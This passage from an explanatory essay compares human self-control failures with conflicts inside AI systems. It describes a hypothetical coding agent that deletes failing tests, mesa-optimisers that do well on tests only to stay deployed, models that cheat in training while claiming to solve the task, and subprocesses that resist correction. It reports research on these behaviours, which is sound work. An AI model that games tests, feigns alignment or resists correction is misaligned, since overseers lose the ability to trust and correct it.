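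A 2010 review pooled 198 tests and found an average effect of about *d* = 0.6. Here *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by the typical spread of scores. At 0.6, the average depleted person does worse than about 73% of people who are not depleted. A later analysis found signs that journals had published the successful tests and not the failed ones. The corrected estimate was about 0.2, not statistically distinguishable from zero. Baumeister and a colleague replied that this analysis contained errors. Other psychologists doubted that such corrections can give a precise figure, so new data were needed to settle the dispute.

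In 2016, Martin Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis, who had worked on the 2010 review, published a replication with 2,141 participants in 23 laboratories. They registered their methods in advance, and all the laboratories used the same procedure. The effect size was 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. They were cautious about the result. The Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Self-Control as Limited Resource* quotes them calling it "only one source" of evidence.

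Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs objected to the procedure. In the reply quoted in Discover's *The End of Ego Depletion Theory*, they say that discussions had stalled and that they felt pressed to suggest something quickly. They suggested a task that Sripada and colleagues had used in 2014, and no other option was available. They say they agreed to it without accepting it as a definitive test. They add that they and many others had found the effect repeatedly over two decades, and they promise their own replication with better-tested procedures.

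Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, reported a replication of this kind with 3,531 participants in 36 laboratories, each using one of two procedures. The effect size was 0.06 and not statistically significant. The data were four times more likely under no effect than under an effect of around 0.3, the alternative the researchers had set. Since a leading defender of the theory ran this project, the complaint about the 2016 task is much weaker here.

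Defenders still have some replies. In an exploratory analysis, Vohs and colleagues found a larger effect among participants who reported more fatigue, so the tasks may not have tired most people enough. That is possible, but an exploratory finding needs a separate test. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021) also found a small, statistically significant effect of 0.10, or 0.16 without participants who might have responded at random. Its 1,775 participants, in 12 laboratories, first did the Stroop task, in which people typically name the colour of the ink while ignoring the word it spells. Then they had to look away from a target that attracts the gaze, much as in the moving-cross task described earlier.

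An effect of 0.10 puts the average depleted person below about 54% of the others. It may be real, but it is far too small to explain why a man who refused cigarettes all day smokes a packet at night. But the experiments used short laboratory tasks, so they don't rule out a larger effect from a whole day of restraint.

Some researchers proposed that self-control uses up glucose in the blood, but in several experiments people's self-control recovered after they tasted a sweet drink without swallowing it. Michael Inzlicht and Brandon Schmeichel argue instead that exertion changes what people are motivated to do and what they notice, so the planner has as much power as before but uses it less. A 2020 study of 686 people gave this some support. After a depleting task, participants seemed less willing to put in further effort, but their ability to inhibit a response was unimpaired.

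These results don't count against the earlier cake experiment, because it burdened people at the moment of choice, whereas ego depletion concerns effects that remain after the burden has gone. They do weaken models that assume a stock of willpower, such as the one in *Think, but Not Too Much*, which combines that stock with an automatic process that learns from reward. Its agents may waste their willpower on early decisions and give in later, or may settle into using none even when full self-control would be efficient. The first prediction depends on the assumption that willpower used on early decisions is unavailable for later ones.

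### Which routes need a living body

Pre-emption can happen in an agent without a body if a learned response can produce an act before any deliberation. Developers can build such an agent by letting it issue commands without first writing out its reasoning. If the coding agent's strongest response to a failing test is to delete the test, it may do so before it has formed any plan.

Reinforcement happens only while the agent is still learning. While developers are training the coding agent with reward for passing tests, each successful trick makes the next more likely. Once they stop updating the network, the agent can delete a hundred tests without strengthening its learned tendency to do so. Nicotine withdrawal also makes the smoker's craving worse when he abstains. An artificial agent has nothing comparable unless someone builds in a need that grows when it goes unmet.

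Rationalisation is possible in any agent whose drives affect its reasoning and whose reasoning affects its actions. In a language model, the same network produces both the reasoning and the commands, so a pull towards passing tests could shape both. If some of the rewarded runs in training contained an excuse followed by a trick, training would have reinforced the excuse along with the trick. This argument is based on how training works, and only experiments can show whether a given model rationalises in this way.

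A cascade requires a record of the agent's own past acts. The coding agent has one within a single session, because its earlier commands stay in the text it continues from. After deleting one test, it may treat deletion as the accepted way of working on this program. A new session without the old text would remove that influence. Ainslie's mechanism also requires the agent to forecast its later choices and discount them hyperbolically. Reinforcement learning normally discounts by a fixed factor per step, which does not produce preference reversals. But a designer could choose a hyperbolic rule, and a model trained on human writing might imitate human impatience.

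Instinctive drift depends on tendencies that existed before training. Breland and Breland blamed their surprise partly on the assumption that an animal arrives in the laboratory as a blank slate. A language model isn't a blank slate either when developers begin to train it with reward, because it has already learned a great deal from text. We can't tell from the animal cases whether the tendencies it learned from text can reassert themselves as the pigs' instincts did.

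Exhaustion is the least likely to carry over to a language model. The model has no blood sugar or muscles, and refusing to tamper fifty times uses up nothing that it needs for the fifty-first refusal. It may still behave worse late in a long session, but because of goal drift rather than fatigue, for instance because the original instruction is now a tiny part of the text.

Developers could test the coding agent for cascades. They would copy it just after its first deletion, restore the deleted test in both copies, and replace every trace of the deletion in one copy's context with harmless text of the same length. If, over many runs, the copy that still has the record of its lapse tampers more often, the record is probably responsible. If both copies tamper equally often, the first deletion was a sign of a pull that was already there.

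## Subprocesses that pursue their own goals

The drives described so far came from evolution, habit or training. A planner can also create a drive by giving part of its task to a subprocess, a computation started or learned inside an agent to handle part of its work. The subprocess has become a drive if it keeps pursuing its part after the planner has chosen something else.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use the term "subsystem alignment" for the problem of preventing an agent's subprocesses from pursuing their own goals. They trace the conflict between an agent's parts to subgoals, pointers and search. They wrote the survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the theory of AI safety. It is informal and contains no experiments.

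### Subgoals, pointers and search

Splitting a large task into subgoals may be the only efficient way to do it. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent that builds houses should not start a helper that cares only about stairs. Such a helper might use up the timber meant for the roof, or resist if the owner decides on a bungalow, which needs no stairs. The helper should care about stairs only as part of a house. But if it kept in mind everything that makes a good house, it would be a second house-builder, and dividing the work would save no effort.

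The helper therefore needs a simpler proxy for the main goal, and it may end up pursuing the proxy instead. If the builder judges the stairs by the helper's reports, the helper can succeed by writing convincing reports about bad stairs. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once someone tries to maximise it. Suppose the coding agent starts a helper, asks it to get the three failing tests to pass and looks only at the test results. The helper can satisfy that check by deleting the tests. The planner's goal was to fix the code, but it has set up the same faulty check that the agent's developers used in training.

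Searching for a helper that nobody knows how to design can produce a system with its own goal. Engineers already find it easier to write a program that searches for a good translation system than to write the translation system. If the search covers a rich enough range of candidates, the system it selects may itself search for ways to reach a goal. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a search for something that makes pizza. It might find a system whose goals are kneading dough and chopping ingredients, since that system would have made good pizza whenever the search tested it. They think people might be able to align the helpers they design in full and the subgoals an AI starts explicitly, but systems found by search are harder to align because nobody chose their goals.

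### Subgoals with limits

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), an earlier forum version of the argument, objects that it seems to assume every subagent has long-term goals. A planner could instead set a time limit on a subgoal, or allow only certain actions or the usual strategies. When Shah writes a post, he aims to make it good and hardly thinks about how it serves his other goals, yet he doesn't recheck every word or compress every sentence. He suggests this may be because he consults his overall goals only when he considers an unfamiliar strategy, or because the subgoal has a built-in time limit.

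Shah is right that subgoals alone do not produce a rival. A helper that stops after an hour, or as soon as the planner changes its plan, would fail the persistence test and so would not be a drive. But the limits have to rule out harmful acts as well as prolonged pursuit of a goal, because the coding agent's helper needs only a few seconds to delete three tests. A search could also select a helper that nobody had given any limits.

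Another commenter, nostalgebraist, notes that engineers handle many problems of this kind by restricting what a component can output. One of nostalgebraist's machine learning models only chooses which items from a list a user will see, so even a superhuman system in its place could do little harm. David Manheim replies that the difficulty remains whenever the planner cannot tell the component its full goal, however intelligent the component is. Restricting the output limits the damage but doesn't make the component's choices good. For example, if the coding agent's helper could only name the line where it suspects a fault, it couldn't change the tests, but it might still name the wrong line. A helper that has to edit the program can't be restricted this tightly.

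### Outwitting one's own parts

Demski and Garrabrant warn against designs that depend on a planner outsmarting its subprocesses, unless someone can explain why it will always be able to. They want designs to be robust to relative scale, meaning that the agent still works, or fails gracefully, when one part becomes much more capable than another.

Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent with one part that forms beliefs and another that acts, using those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the acting part becomes far more capable than the believing part, fooling the believing part may become easier than succeeding. Demski and Garrabrant admit that treating the two parts as separate agents is unrealistic. When a reader asked how the believing part could be too strong, Garrabrant described one that falsifies a few beliefs to gain control of the agent, then destroys everything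 surprising so that its predictions come true. He called this "pretty unrealistic" and thought a system was much more likely to go wrong in some random direction.

They also mention an example from ordinary engineering, the generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fakes, such as images, and another is trained to tell them from real examples. Each learns from the other, and training can fail if one gets too strong, because the signal they learn from disappears. This shows that a design can depend on its parts being evenly matched, although neither network tries to take over.

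The warning applies to any planner that keeps control by inspecting its subprocesses' work. Suppose the coding agent's planner reads every edit its helper makes and rejects the tricks it notices. This works while the planner is better at spotting tricks than the helper is at producing them. If the developers then replace the helper with a more capable model, the planner may miss some tricks even though neither part's goals have changed. Locking the test files would be more robust, provided the helper cannot bypass the lock.

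### When training selects a planner

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a different way a system can end up with an unwanted goal. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective the system explicitly represents. The person who designed the bottle cap was an optimiser, but the cap itself isn't, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything.

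A learning algorithm is an optimiser because it searches through possible settings of a neural network for those that do well on a training objective, such as reward. Sometimes the network it finds also searches, in this case for plans. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word they give as the opposite of "meta", and call the learning algorithm the base optimiser. The base objective is what training selects for, and the mesa-objective is what the network uses to choose between plans.

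In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, developers train an agent to find its way through mazes in which every door happens to be red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A different objective, which gives 1 for reaching something red, produces the same score in every training maze, so training on reward cannot favour either one. The developers then put the agent in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. An agent that learned to seek doors goes to a blue door, while one that learned to seek red things goes just as skilfully to a red object. Hubinger and colleagues call the second agent pseudo-aligned because its goal matched the base objective only on the training mazes.

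The stairs helper and the red-seeking agent have different origins. The house-builder starts its helper at run time, while it is working on a house. The helper is one part of the builder, whose planner is still there to inspect it, correct it or stop it. The red-seeking agent, by contrast, is the whole network, and a training process selected it before it began to work. Training is usually a simple algorithm, not an agent that decides to create another agent. Once training ends, the base objective no longer has any effect on what the network does. (A person's innate drives, if Byrnes is right, go on training the planner for life.)

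Hubinger and colleagues warn readers not to take "mesa-optimiser" to mean a subsystem or subagent. Mesa-optimisation can give a network a goal that conflicts with what its developers wanted without creating any conflict inside the network. For example, an agent whose developers wanted it to go to a blue door may walk past the door to a red lamp and still have complete self-control.

The two processes can also occur together. Suppose the coding agent, during its job, trains a small model to find faults in the billing program. This training is a search, and the small model could become a mesa-optimiser with its own objective. It would also be part of the agent that selected it. Demski and Garrabrant use "mesa-optimiser" more broadly than Hubinger and colleagues, for any optimiser that another search has found, so their use of the term covers this case.

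Both works are arguments about what could happen. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimisers were very poorly understood. They offered human evolution as a kind of existence proof, since people may decide not to have children, but did not expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny.

### Managing a part or trusting it

One proposal from the alignment community classifies subagents by how closely the rest of the agent controls them. Suppose an agent wants caffeine, decides on coffee and starts a subprocess to get some. The coffee machine is broken, so the agent switches to tea. An unmanaged subprocess would keep pursuing coffee, and might push the agent to walk to a coffee shop or sabotage the process boiling water for tea. A managed subprocess gives up, because the agent can limit what it considers, inspect its work, punish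 it, alter it or shut it down. The distinction is a matter of degree, and is meant to replace the usual one between goals an agent has for their own sake and goals that serve as means.

The coffee example is convincing only for a subprocess that foresees the consequences of the switch to tea and acts to prevent them. Shah's point about limited subgoals applies here, since most computations that one program starts for another end when the first program stops them. The proposal suggests that human minds developed general methods for managing their subagents because clashes between subagents were so disruptive. Critics who think that human subagents act in turn, as in the pizza example, find this implausible. The distinction is useful for examining a design, but nobody has measured it in a person or a network.

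According to the same proposal, closely managing a subprocess weakens it, because keeping it away from a few forbidden ideas means blocking many useful ones nearby, and a subprocess that keeps running into these barriers is too unreliable to build on. The evidence is personal observation and the common advice against micromanaging employees. One reader countered that someone who is made to eat healthily may have more energy for everything else. The component that picks items from a list also loses nothing by having a narrow output, because its task requires nothing more. The harm from management probably depends on how well the restriction fits the task.

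Developers could measure how much managing the helpers reduces the coding agent's performance. They could let some helpers edit only the code that calculates discounts, give others access to everything, and compare how many faults each group repairs correctly. If the restricted helpers did just as well and tampered less, management would have reduced tampering without hurting performance on that task. If the fault lay in another file, the restricted helpers would all fail.

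The proposal's alternative is to choose trustworthy subprocesses. A subprocess that values honesty, openness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) would cooperate without being controlled, so neither it nor the agent would have to limit the other. If the agent could identify such subprocesses, it would avoid the work of managing them, but the proposal includes no method for identifying them.

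Good behavior in tests may not show that a system is safe. Demski and Garrabrant describe a mesa-optimiser that becomes aware of the search that is selecting it. It might do well on the tests only to be kept, and stop pretending once it detects that testing is over. Developers normally judge a trained system by its average performance, but this system could fail just once, at the moment when failure would do the most damage.

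They use a simplified problem to show how far testing could fall short. Someone wants a program that only ever prints 1, a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and nobody can understand the code. Some programs print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. Among all programs of length L there is a longest such delay, and an observer who had seen more 1s than that could be certain that a program of this length was safe. This longest delay is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. So no computable rule for how long to test, such as 2 to the power of L steps, is enough for every L. The average delay also outgrows every computable function, even if all but one of the programs of length L are easy cases, because the longest delay is still too large after dividing by the number of programs.

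The result shows that a long record of good behavior cannot by itself guarantee trustworthiness. It doesn't show that trust is impossible, because it concerns arbitrary programs that nobody can read, while trained networks are not arbitrary and developers can examine what happens inside them. The proposal's claim about choosing parts for trustworthiness has the weakest support of its claims, because it assumes that the agent can already tell which parts are trustworthy.

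### Planning and competing goals in small networks

An early experiment on competing goals used a small network that moves a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right part of the maze. When researchers later put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) identified eleven channels (layers of internal numbers laid out like a map) that seemed to track the cheese. The researchers edited these channels to try to send the mouse to squares they chose.

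On mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing one of these channels gave an average normalised probability of 0.647 for the path to the chosen square. Editing all eleven raised it only to 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either, so the researchers concluded that the network had other cheese-seeking mechanisms they had not found. Deleting the circuit thought to produce a drive could likewise fail to remove it, since the drive may come from several places.

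Researchers have since found planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained without an explicit model of the game. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal numbers, to predict for each square how the agent would next enter it and which way it would next push a box off it. Together these predictions formed a route, which improved when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before playing.

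To test whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long way to reach the same solution. The agent normally took the short way. They then altered its internal numbers to represent that it would never use the short way and would start along the long one. They did this in 200 levels of each type and counted a success only when the agent solved the level by the long way. As a baseline, they made changes of similar size using random probes.

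| Layer altered | Agent's own route changed | Random baseline | Box's route changed | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The baselines varied a lot between repetitions, but the gap is wide for the agent's own route at every layer. It is narrowest for the box's route at the first layer.

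*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces how a similar Sokoban network builds its plans. The network stores future moves in 59 channels and extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route hits a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase it. Erasing what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

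Two routes can compete inside this network. When a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down, both routes appeared at first. The slightly stronger one then suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two, both stayed active. However, both routes serve the same goal, and once the network has settled on one, the other does not persist, so this competition fails the persistence test.

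Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their network is a mesa-optimiser and that its learned values differ harmlessly from its reward. Training deducted 0.1 from the reward for every step, but the planning channels do not represent route length. The network tends to take short routes because it plans a route from both ends, and the ends of a shorter route usually meet first. The researchers were able to exploit this to make it take the longer of two paths. Their evidence that the network plans is strong, because changing the plans changed its behavior. It is less certain that the network meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimiser, which requires an explicitly represented objective. Its tendency to take short routes is a by-product of how the search runs.

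Neither the maze result nor the Sokoban result demonstrates a planner in conflict with a drive. The editing experiment doesn't show that the maze network plans, though it has competing goals, and the competing routes in the Sokoban networks' planning share a goal. Bush and colleagues also say that it remains unanswered whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

Evidence from language models is harder to interpret. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that probes decoded a rough map and multi-step plans from a language model moving through a grid, and that the model's actions were broadly consistent with them. But a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change the Sokoban agent's next move, they succeeded in 53.2% of cases by altering the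 channels they had identified for the agent's own movement, but in only 20.7% by using a probe for the same movement.

Developers also train large models in several stages, and each stage might give the model a separate tendency. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a toy version of this, in which agents learn to pursue one object and then a different one in a second stage. The aim is to predict from an agent's training history what it will pursue in a new environment.

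### Whether the parts are agents

Kulveit (2024), in *Hierarchical Agency*, argues that AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of agents made up of other agents. Just as companies contain departments and states contain citizens, he thinks an AI system might learn one part that tracks helpfulness and another that tracks harmlessness. He compares the situation to the time before game theory, when people knew a good deal about conflict from war and games but had no common mathematics for it. The theory he wants, which he has not yet developed, would let each level have its own beliefs, as well as goals about other levels, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal. He hopes it could also express what it means for an agent to be kind to its parts, so that they could bargain instead of being suppressed.

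Kulveit has no satisfactory rule for when a collection of agents is itself an agent. In practice he follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett and asks whether treating the collection as an agent helps predict its behavior. A reader of his post suggested a stricter rule, under which a decision shows intent only if some set of beliefs and preferences would make it the single best choice. Under this rule, two players who each choose at random in a guessing game can each have intent even though the pair has none.

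Critics reply that the components of a mind are rarely agents in any useful sense. They expect the first very capable AI systems to have parts with different abilities and tendencies, but doubt that calling these parts agents will explain much. They add that the view of the mind as many agents is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. Defenders answer that the whole need not be powerful to count as an agent. For example, a university's tea society has aims of its own, though it has little power over its members.

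*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that any measurement could settle whether a subprocess has its own goals. It argues that goal-directedness is not an objective property that researchers can measure, and that attributing a goal to a system shows only how well a formal model fits it. One difficulty is distinguishing a goal from a more specific version of it, such as reaching a door from reaching a red door.

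Researchers can still compare what different descriptions predict. Calling the two Sokoban routes rival agents adds nothing, because the strengths of the connections between them already explain which one wins. The coding agent's helper could be different, and the substitution test would help show whether it only has a habit of deleting failing tests or is pursuing the goal of making tests pass.

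## Language models that act against their own judgement

In a language model, the planner could be the process that compares possible answers or commands, chooses one, and would choose differently if the facts changed. For example, if the user told the coding agent that the three failing tests were out of date, a planner would reconsider whether to delete them. A drive could be as narrow as a pull towards one memorised number or as broad as a pull towards familiar choices.

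A model's written reasoning can mislead someone who reads it for signs of a planner and a drive. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training runs in which a model learned to cheat while claiming in its reasoning that it was really solving the problem. A reader might conclude that a drive had overridden an honest planner, although the honest plan may never have influenced what the model did. In other runs the model reasoned openly about the cheat, and those runs produced more misbehavior of other kinds.

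A model's reasoning can also exaggerate a conflict. Models learn from many human accounts of temptation and can write a similar one when the situation suggests it. So when a model's words and acts diverge, it may be playing the role of someone in conflict. Alternatively, its reasoning may be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't describe how the model arrived at the act, or the act may simply be an error.

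### Writing 48 when the answer is 24

During training, Claude Opus 4.6, a model the AI developer Anthropic released in February 2026, had to find the area of a triangle. Its working reached −½S = −12, which makes the area S equal to 24, but it wrote 48. Several times it noticed the mistake, restated 24 and wrote 48 again. It wrote that a demon had possessed it. It then derived 24 once more but gave 48 as its final answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a report on its abilities and safety, calls this behavior answer thrashing.

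The cause seems to have been a wrong answer key. Training had rewarded the model for answering 48, although 24 was correct. Anthropic traced the output back through the network and found a feature, a pattern of internal activity, that promotes writing "48". This feature was already active while the model was reading the problem. At the same stage, a tool that describes internal activity in words produced the phrase "the standard answer is 48". The pull towards 48 was therefore present before the model began its working and persisted through it.

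Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) estimates that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of that model's training transcripts, around 70% less often than in Opus 4.6. This implies a rate of roughly 0.03% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the right output, but occasionally it gave up and returned an empty one. Anthropic does not expect thrashing at an appreciable rate in real use of either model.

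Mythos Preview also thrashed on variable names in code, so wrong answer keys do not explain every case. *Answer Thrashing*, a set of notes on the card, describes two examples. In one, the model kept writing 81.0 milliwatts when its reasoning gave 405 or 810. In the other, it was trying to type "UseDefaultIfEmpty" and kept producing "UseFieldNameByDefault". Anthropic now thinks that memorised sequences can cause the behavior whether or not they are answers.

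The error could come from a drive overriding the planner or from a faulty memory. Random error is a poor explanation, because random slips would sometimes produce 42 or 28. The model returns to the same wrong number after every correction, so the error passes the persistence test, as does a man's habit of calling his second wife by his first wife's name. The memorised number is therefore a small drive, and the two explanations are partly compatible. They differ on how much of the model's behaviour is affected. A faulty memory might affect only the characters the model types, whereas a broader drive would also affect its calculations or lead it to find other ways of delivering the same result.

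Developers could check this by asking for the area plus one after the model's reasoning has settled on 24. An answer of 25 would suggest that the model is drawn only to writing the characters "48", while 49 would suggest that it was calculating with the wrong value. They could also suppress the feature that promotes "48" in one copy of the model and an unrelated feature in another. If only the first copy then wrote 24 reliably, that would be good evidence that the feature was overriding a correct calculation.

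Even then, thrashing would look more like compulsion than akrasia, because the model tried repeatedly to write the right answer and failed.

The outbursts are much weaker evidence of conflict than the repeated number. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic averaged the activity of internal patterns over 40 examples. Patterns associated with stubbornness and outrage jumped when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high during the thrashing and fell when it recovered. Patterns for calm and contentment did the reverse. The timing suggests these patterns respond to the error rather than cause it. Such patterns follow whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, so those for outrage would also rise if the model were writing dialogue for an outraged character. In Opus 4.6, a feature for panic and anxiety was active during thrashing, but also during many long stretches of reasoning with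 no sign of distress.

Anthropic also asked Opus 4.6 about thrashing. One copy described it as "knowing what's right, being unable to act on it". That is a fair description of a divided agent, but Anthropic had shown a draft of the card to some of the copies it interviewed. The model could also have drawn the description from human writing about compulsion. Such a report would be stronger evidence if a copy told nothing about thrashing could predict which problems would trigger it.

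### Working out the best choice and making another

The pull towards 48 is specific to one geometry problem. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied a more general mismatch between reasoning and action. They gave language models a game with several coloured buttons, each of which gives a random reward that varies around its own average. To get the highest total, the model has to balance pressing the best button found so far against trying others that may be better.

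A standard method scores each button by adding its average payout to a bonus, which is larger for buttons the player has tried less often. Suppose green has averaged 0.5 over many presses and gets a bonus of 0.4, so it scores 0.9. Blue has averaged 0.3 over a few presses and gets a bonus of 0.9, so it scores 1.2. The player has never pressed yellow, so the method gives it a bonus large enough to rank it first. Schmied and colleagues would call yellow the optimal choice. They would call blue the greedy choice because it has the highest score among the buttons already tried.

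Schmied and colleagues told Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out this method, compute the scores and act on them, in 64 games of 50 presses. Its reasoning identified the correct button 87% of the time. Yet when the reasoning was correct, the model took the greedy option in 58% of cases and the optimal one in only 21%. (The paper's introduction gives the greedy share as 64%.) They call this failure to act on correct reasoning the knowing-doing gap.

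Under these definitions, the greedy and optimal choices can differ only while the model has never pressed the highest-scoring button. The gap therefore comes largely from a failure to try new options. Consistent with this, the paper also reports that in games with ten buttons, the model had pressed an average of only about 6.5 after 50 turns. When the researchers had the model try every button at the start, it performed almost as well as the standard method.

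The model's wrong choices were mostly of one kind, as a drive towards familiar options would produce. If the model had only made mistakes in copying its result to the final line, they should have been scattered over the other buttons. But the experiment doesn't show that the model acted against its own judgement. The prompt told it which method to use, and it could have worked out correctly what that method recommended without agreeing with the recommendation.

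The reasoning may also be unfaithful, meaning that the calculation had no influence on which button the model pressed. Researchers could test this by editing a score in the written working so that another button came out on top, then checking whether the model chose that button instead. If its choice never followed the edited scores, the calculation would not be guiding it, and there would be no planner for a drive to defeat. Researchers could also ask the model, after the calculation, which button it thought best and why. A model that named yellow for good reasons of its own and then pressed blue would be a much better candidate for internal conflict.

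The smallest model in the study, Gemma2 2B, often just repeated the most frequent action in the record of earlier turns. When one action dominated the record, the model chose it up to 96% of the time, even if it had earned low rewards. The 27B model did so in only 14% of cases. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this tendency comes from the original training on text. Reinforcement learning cut the small model's share of such choices from 70% to 35% when the record contained up to ten repetitions, but the share stayed high when there were many more. An extra reward for trying new buttons raised the share of buttons the model tried from 50% to 70%. The researchers expect larger models to behave similarly, but they did not test the leading ones.

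A much more capable model has shown a different mismatch. Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation whose findings appear in the Mythos Preview card, compared the tasks the model said it preferred with the tasks it chose. Among harmless tasks, its stated preferences only weakly predicted its choices. It tended to report a preference for creative and complex tasks but did not choose them over concrete and simple ones. This need not involve a drive, because the stated preference may belong to the character that training has taught the model to play, and the choices may reflect the model's only real ranking. To find a conflict, Eleos would have to show that the model had settled on a complex task and that something then made it choose the simple one.

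Eleos also found that Mythos Preview wrote cheerful corporate language without protest when a user asked for it, but often declined when the user was indifferent, which it did not do with other mundane tasks. A planner that obeys instructions could be restraining an aversion to this kind of writing, but a single set of preferences in which helping the user outweighs disliking the task would explain the same choices.

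### Recovering from a push added by researchers

In experiments with buttons and tasks, nobody knows in advance whether a drive exists. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, avoided this problem by creating the push themselves. They used activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a network's internal numbers while it writes. They gave five models questions from a list of 38, each asking for an explanation, and boosted an unrelated feature at every step. They set the strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average, compared with around 90 without steering.

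In one example, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability while they boosted a feature for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. A second model scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The feature was still boosted during the second attempt, which included an irrelevant law from optics.

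Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8% of all steered responses. The four smaller models improved like this in fewer than 1% of responses. McKenzie and colleagues found no restarts in 7,892 unsteered responses. They counted only restarts that the model announced in words, so they would have missed silent recoveries.

The push passes the persistence test by design, because the researchers never switch it off. They also tried two changes that resemble the authority test. In one, they instructed the model to stop and get back on track whenever it noticed it was going off topic. In the other, they switched off 26 internal features that respond differently to on-topic and off-topic answers.

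| Llama-3.3-70B under steering | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| No further change | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Instruction to get back on track | 31.7% | 14.8% |
| 26 features switched off | 5.5% | 2.8% |

The instruction made restarts about four times as common, but about half of them succeeded with or without it. The instruction may have strengthened a planner, or it may simply have made phrases such as "wait, that's not right" more likely. Switching off the 26 features had a modest effect that switching off random features did not reproduce, and it also reduced recoveries by 30 to 45% on 20 new questions. These features help produce restarts, but McKenzie and colleagues don't claim to have found a monitoring system.

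Reading its own irrelevant text is enough to make the model restart, which explains much of the behavior without assuming that the model detects the steering inside itself. Without steering, the same model restarted in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases when given off-topic openings that steering had produced, compared with 2 to 3% under steering. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded.

It is unclear how the model stays on topic after correcting itself, while the steering is still active. In 447 cases, McKenzie and colleagues compared how relevant the steered model's text was after different openings. It scored 8.7 with no opening and 30.4 after an on-topic passage of the same length as the model's own correction. The text the model wrote after its correction scored 54.5. Recent on-topic text therefore explains about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the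 correction, which indicates what to avoid, or from internal processes that the correction sets off. To separate these explanations, researchers could leave the corrective text in place and switch off the 26 features only after it. If the answer then drifted back towards body positions, the features would be helping to keep it on topic.

The restart phrases alone are weak evidence of self-control. When the researchers trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on invented examples of self-correction, it restarted more often but was no better at recovering. They tried only one training method and did not train the model under steering, so other training might work better.

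Recovery was most common when the steering was slightly weaker than the researchers' usual level. Much stronger steering made the text collapse into repetition, which left nothing coherent enough to restart. Recovery could also weaken developers' control over a model. Developers use steering to make models more honest or less harmful, and a model that drops irrelevant material might resist those changes too. McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering of that kind.

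### Desperation and cheating

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied patterns that a model's own failures can activate. This is closer to the coding agent's situation after four failed repairs than a push towards body positions, which has nothing to do with the task. The researchers started with 171 words for emotions and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 1,200 short stories about characters feeling each one. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity as it read that emotion's stories, then subtracted the average across all the emotions. This gave them a pattern for each emotion, such as "desperate" or "calm".

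These patterns respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. The "afraid" pattern grew stronger as a user claimed to have taken larger doses of a painkiller, in messages that were otherwise nearly identical. The patterns can also change what the model prefers. The researchers had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and rated each activity on the Elo scale used in chess. Boosting the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average. By the usual Elo formula, the model would then choose that activity 77% of the time over one it had previously liked equally. Boosting the "hostile" pattern lowered ratings by 303 points.

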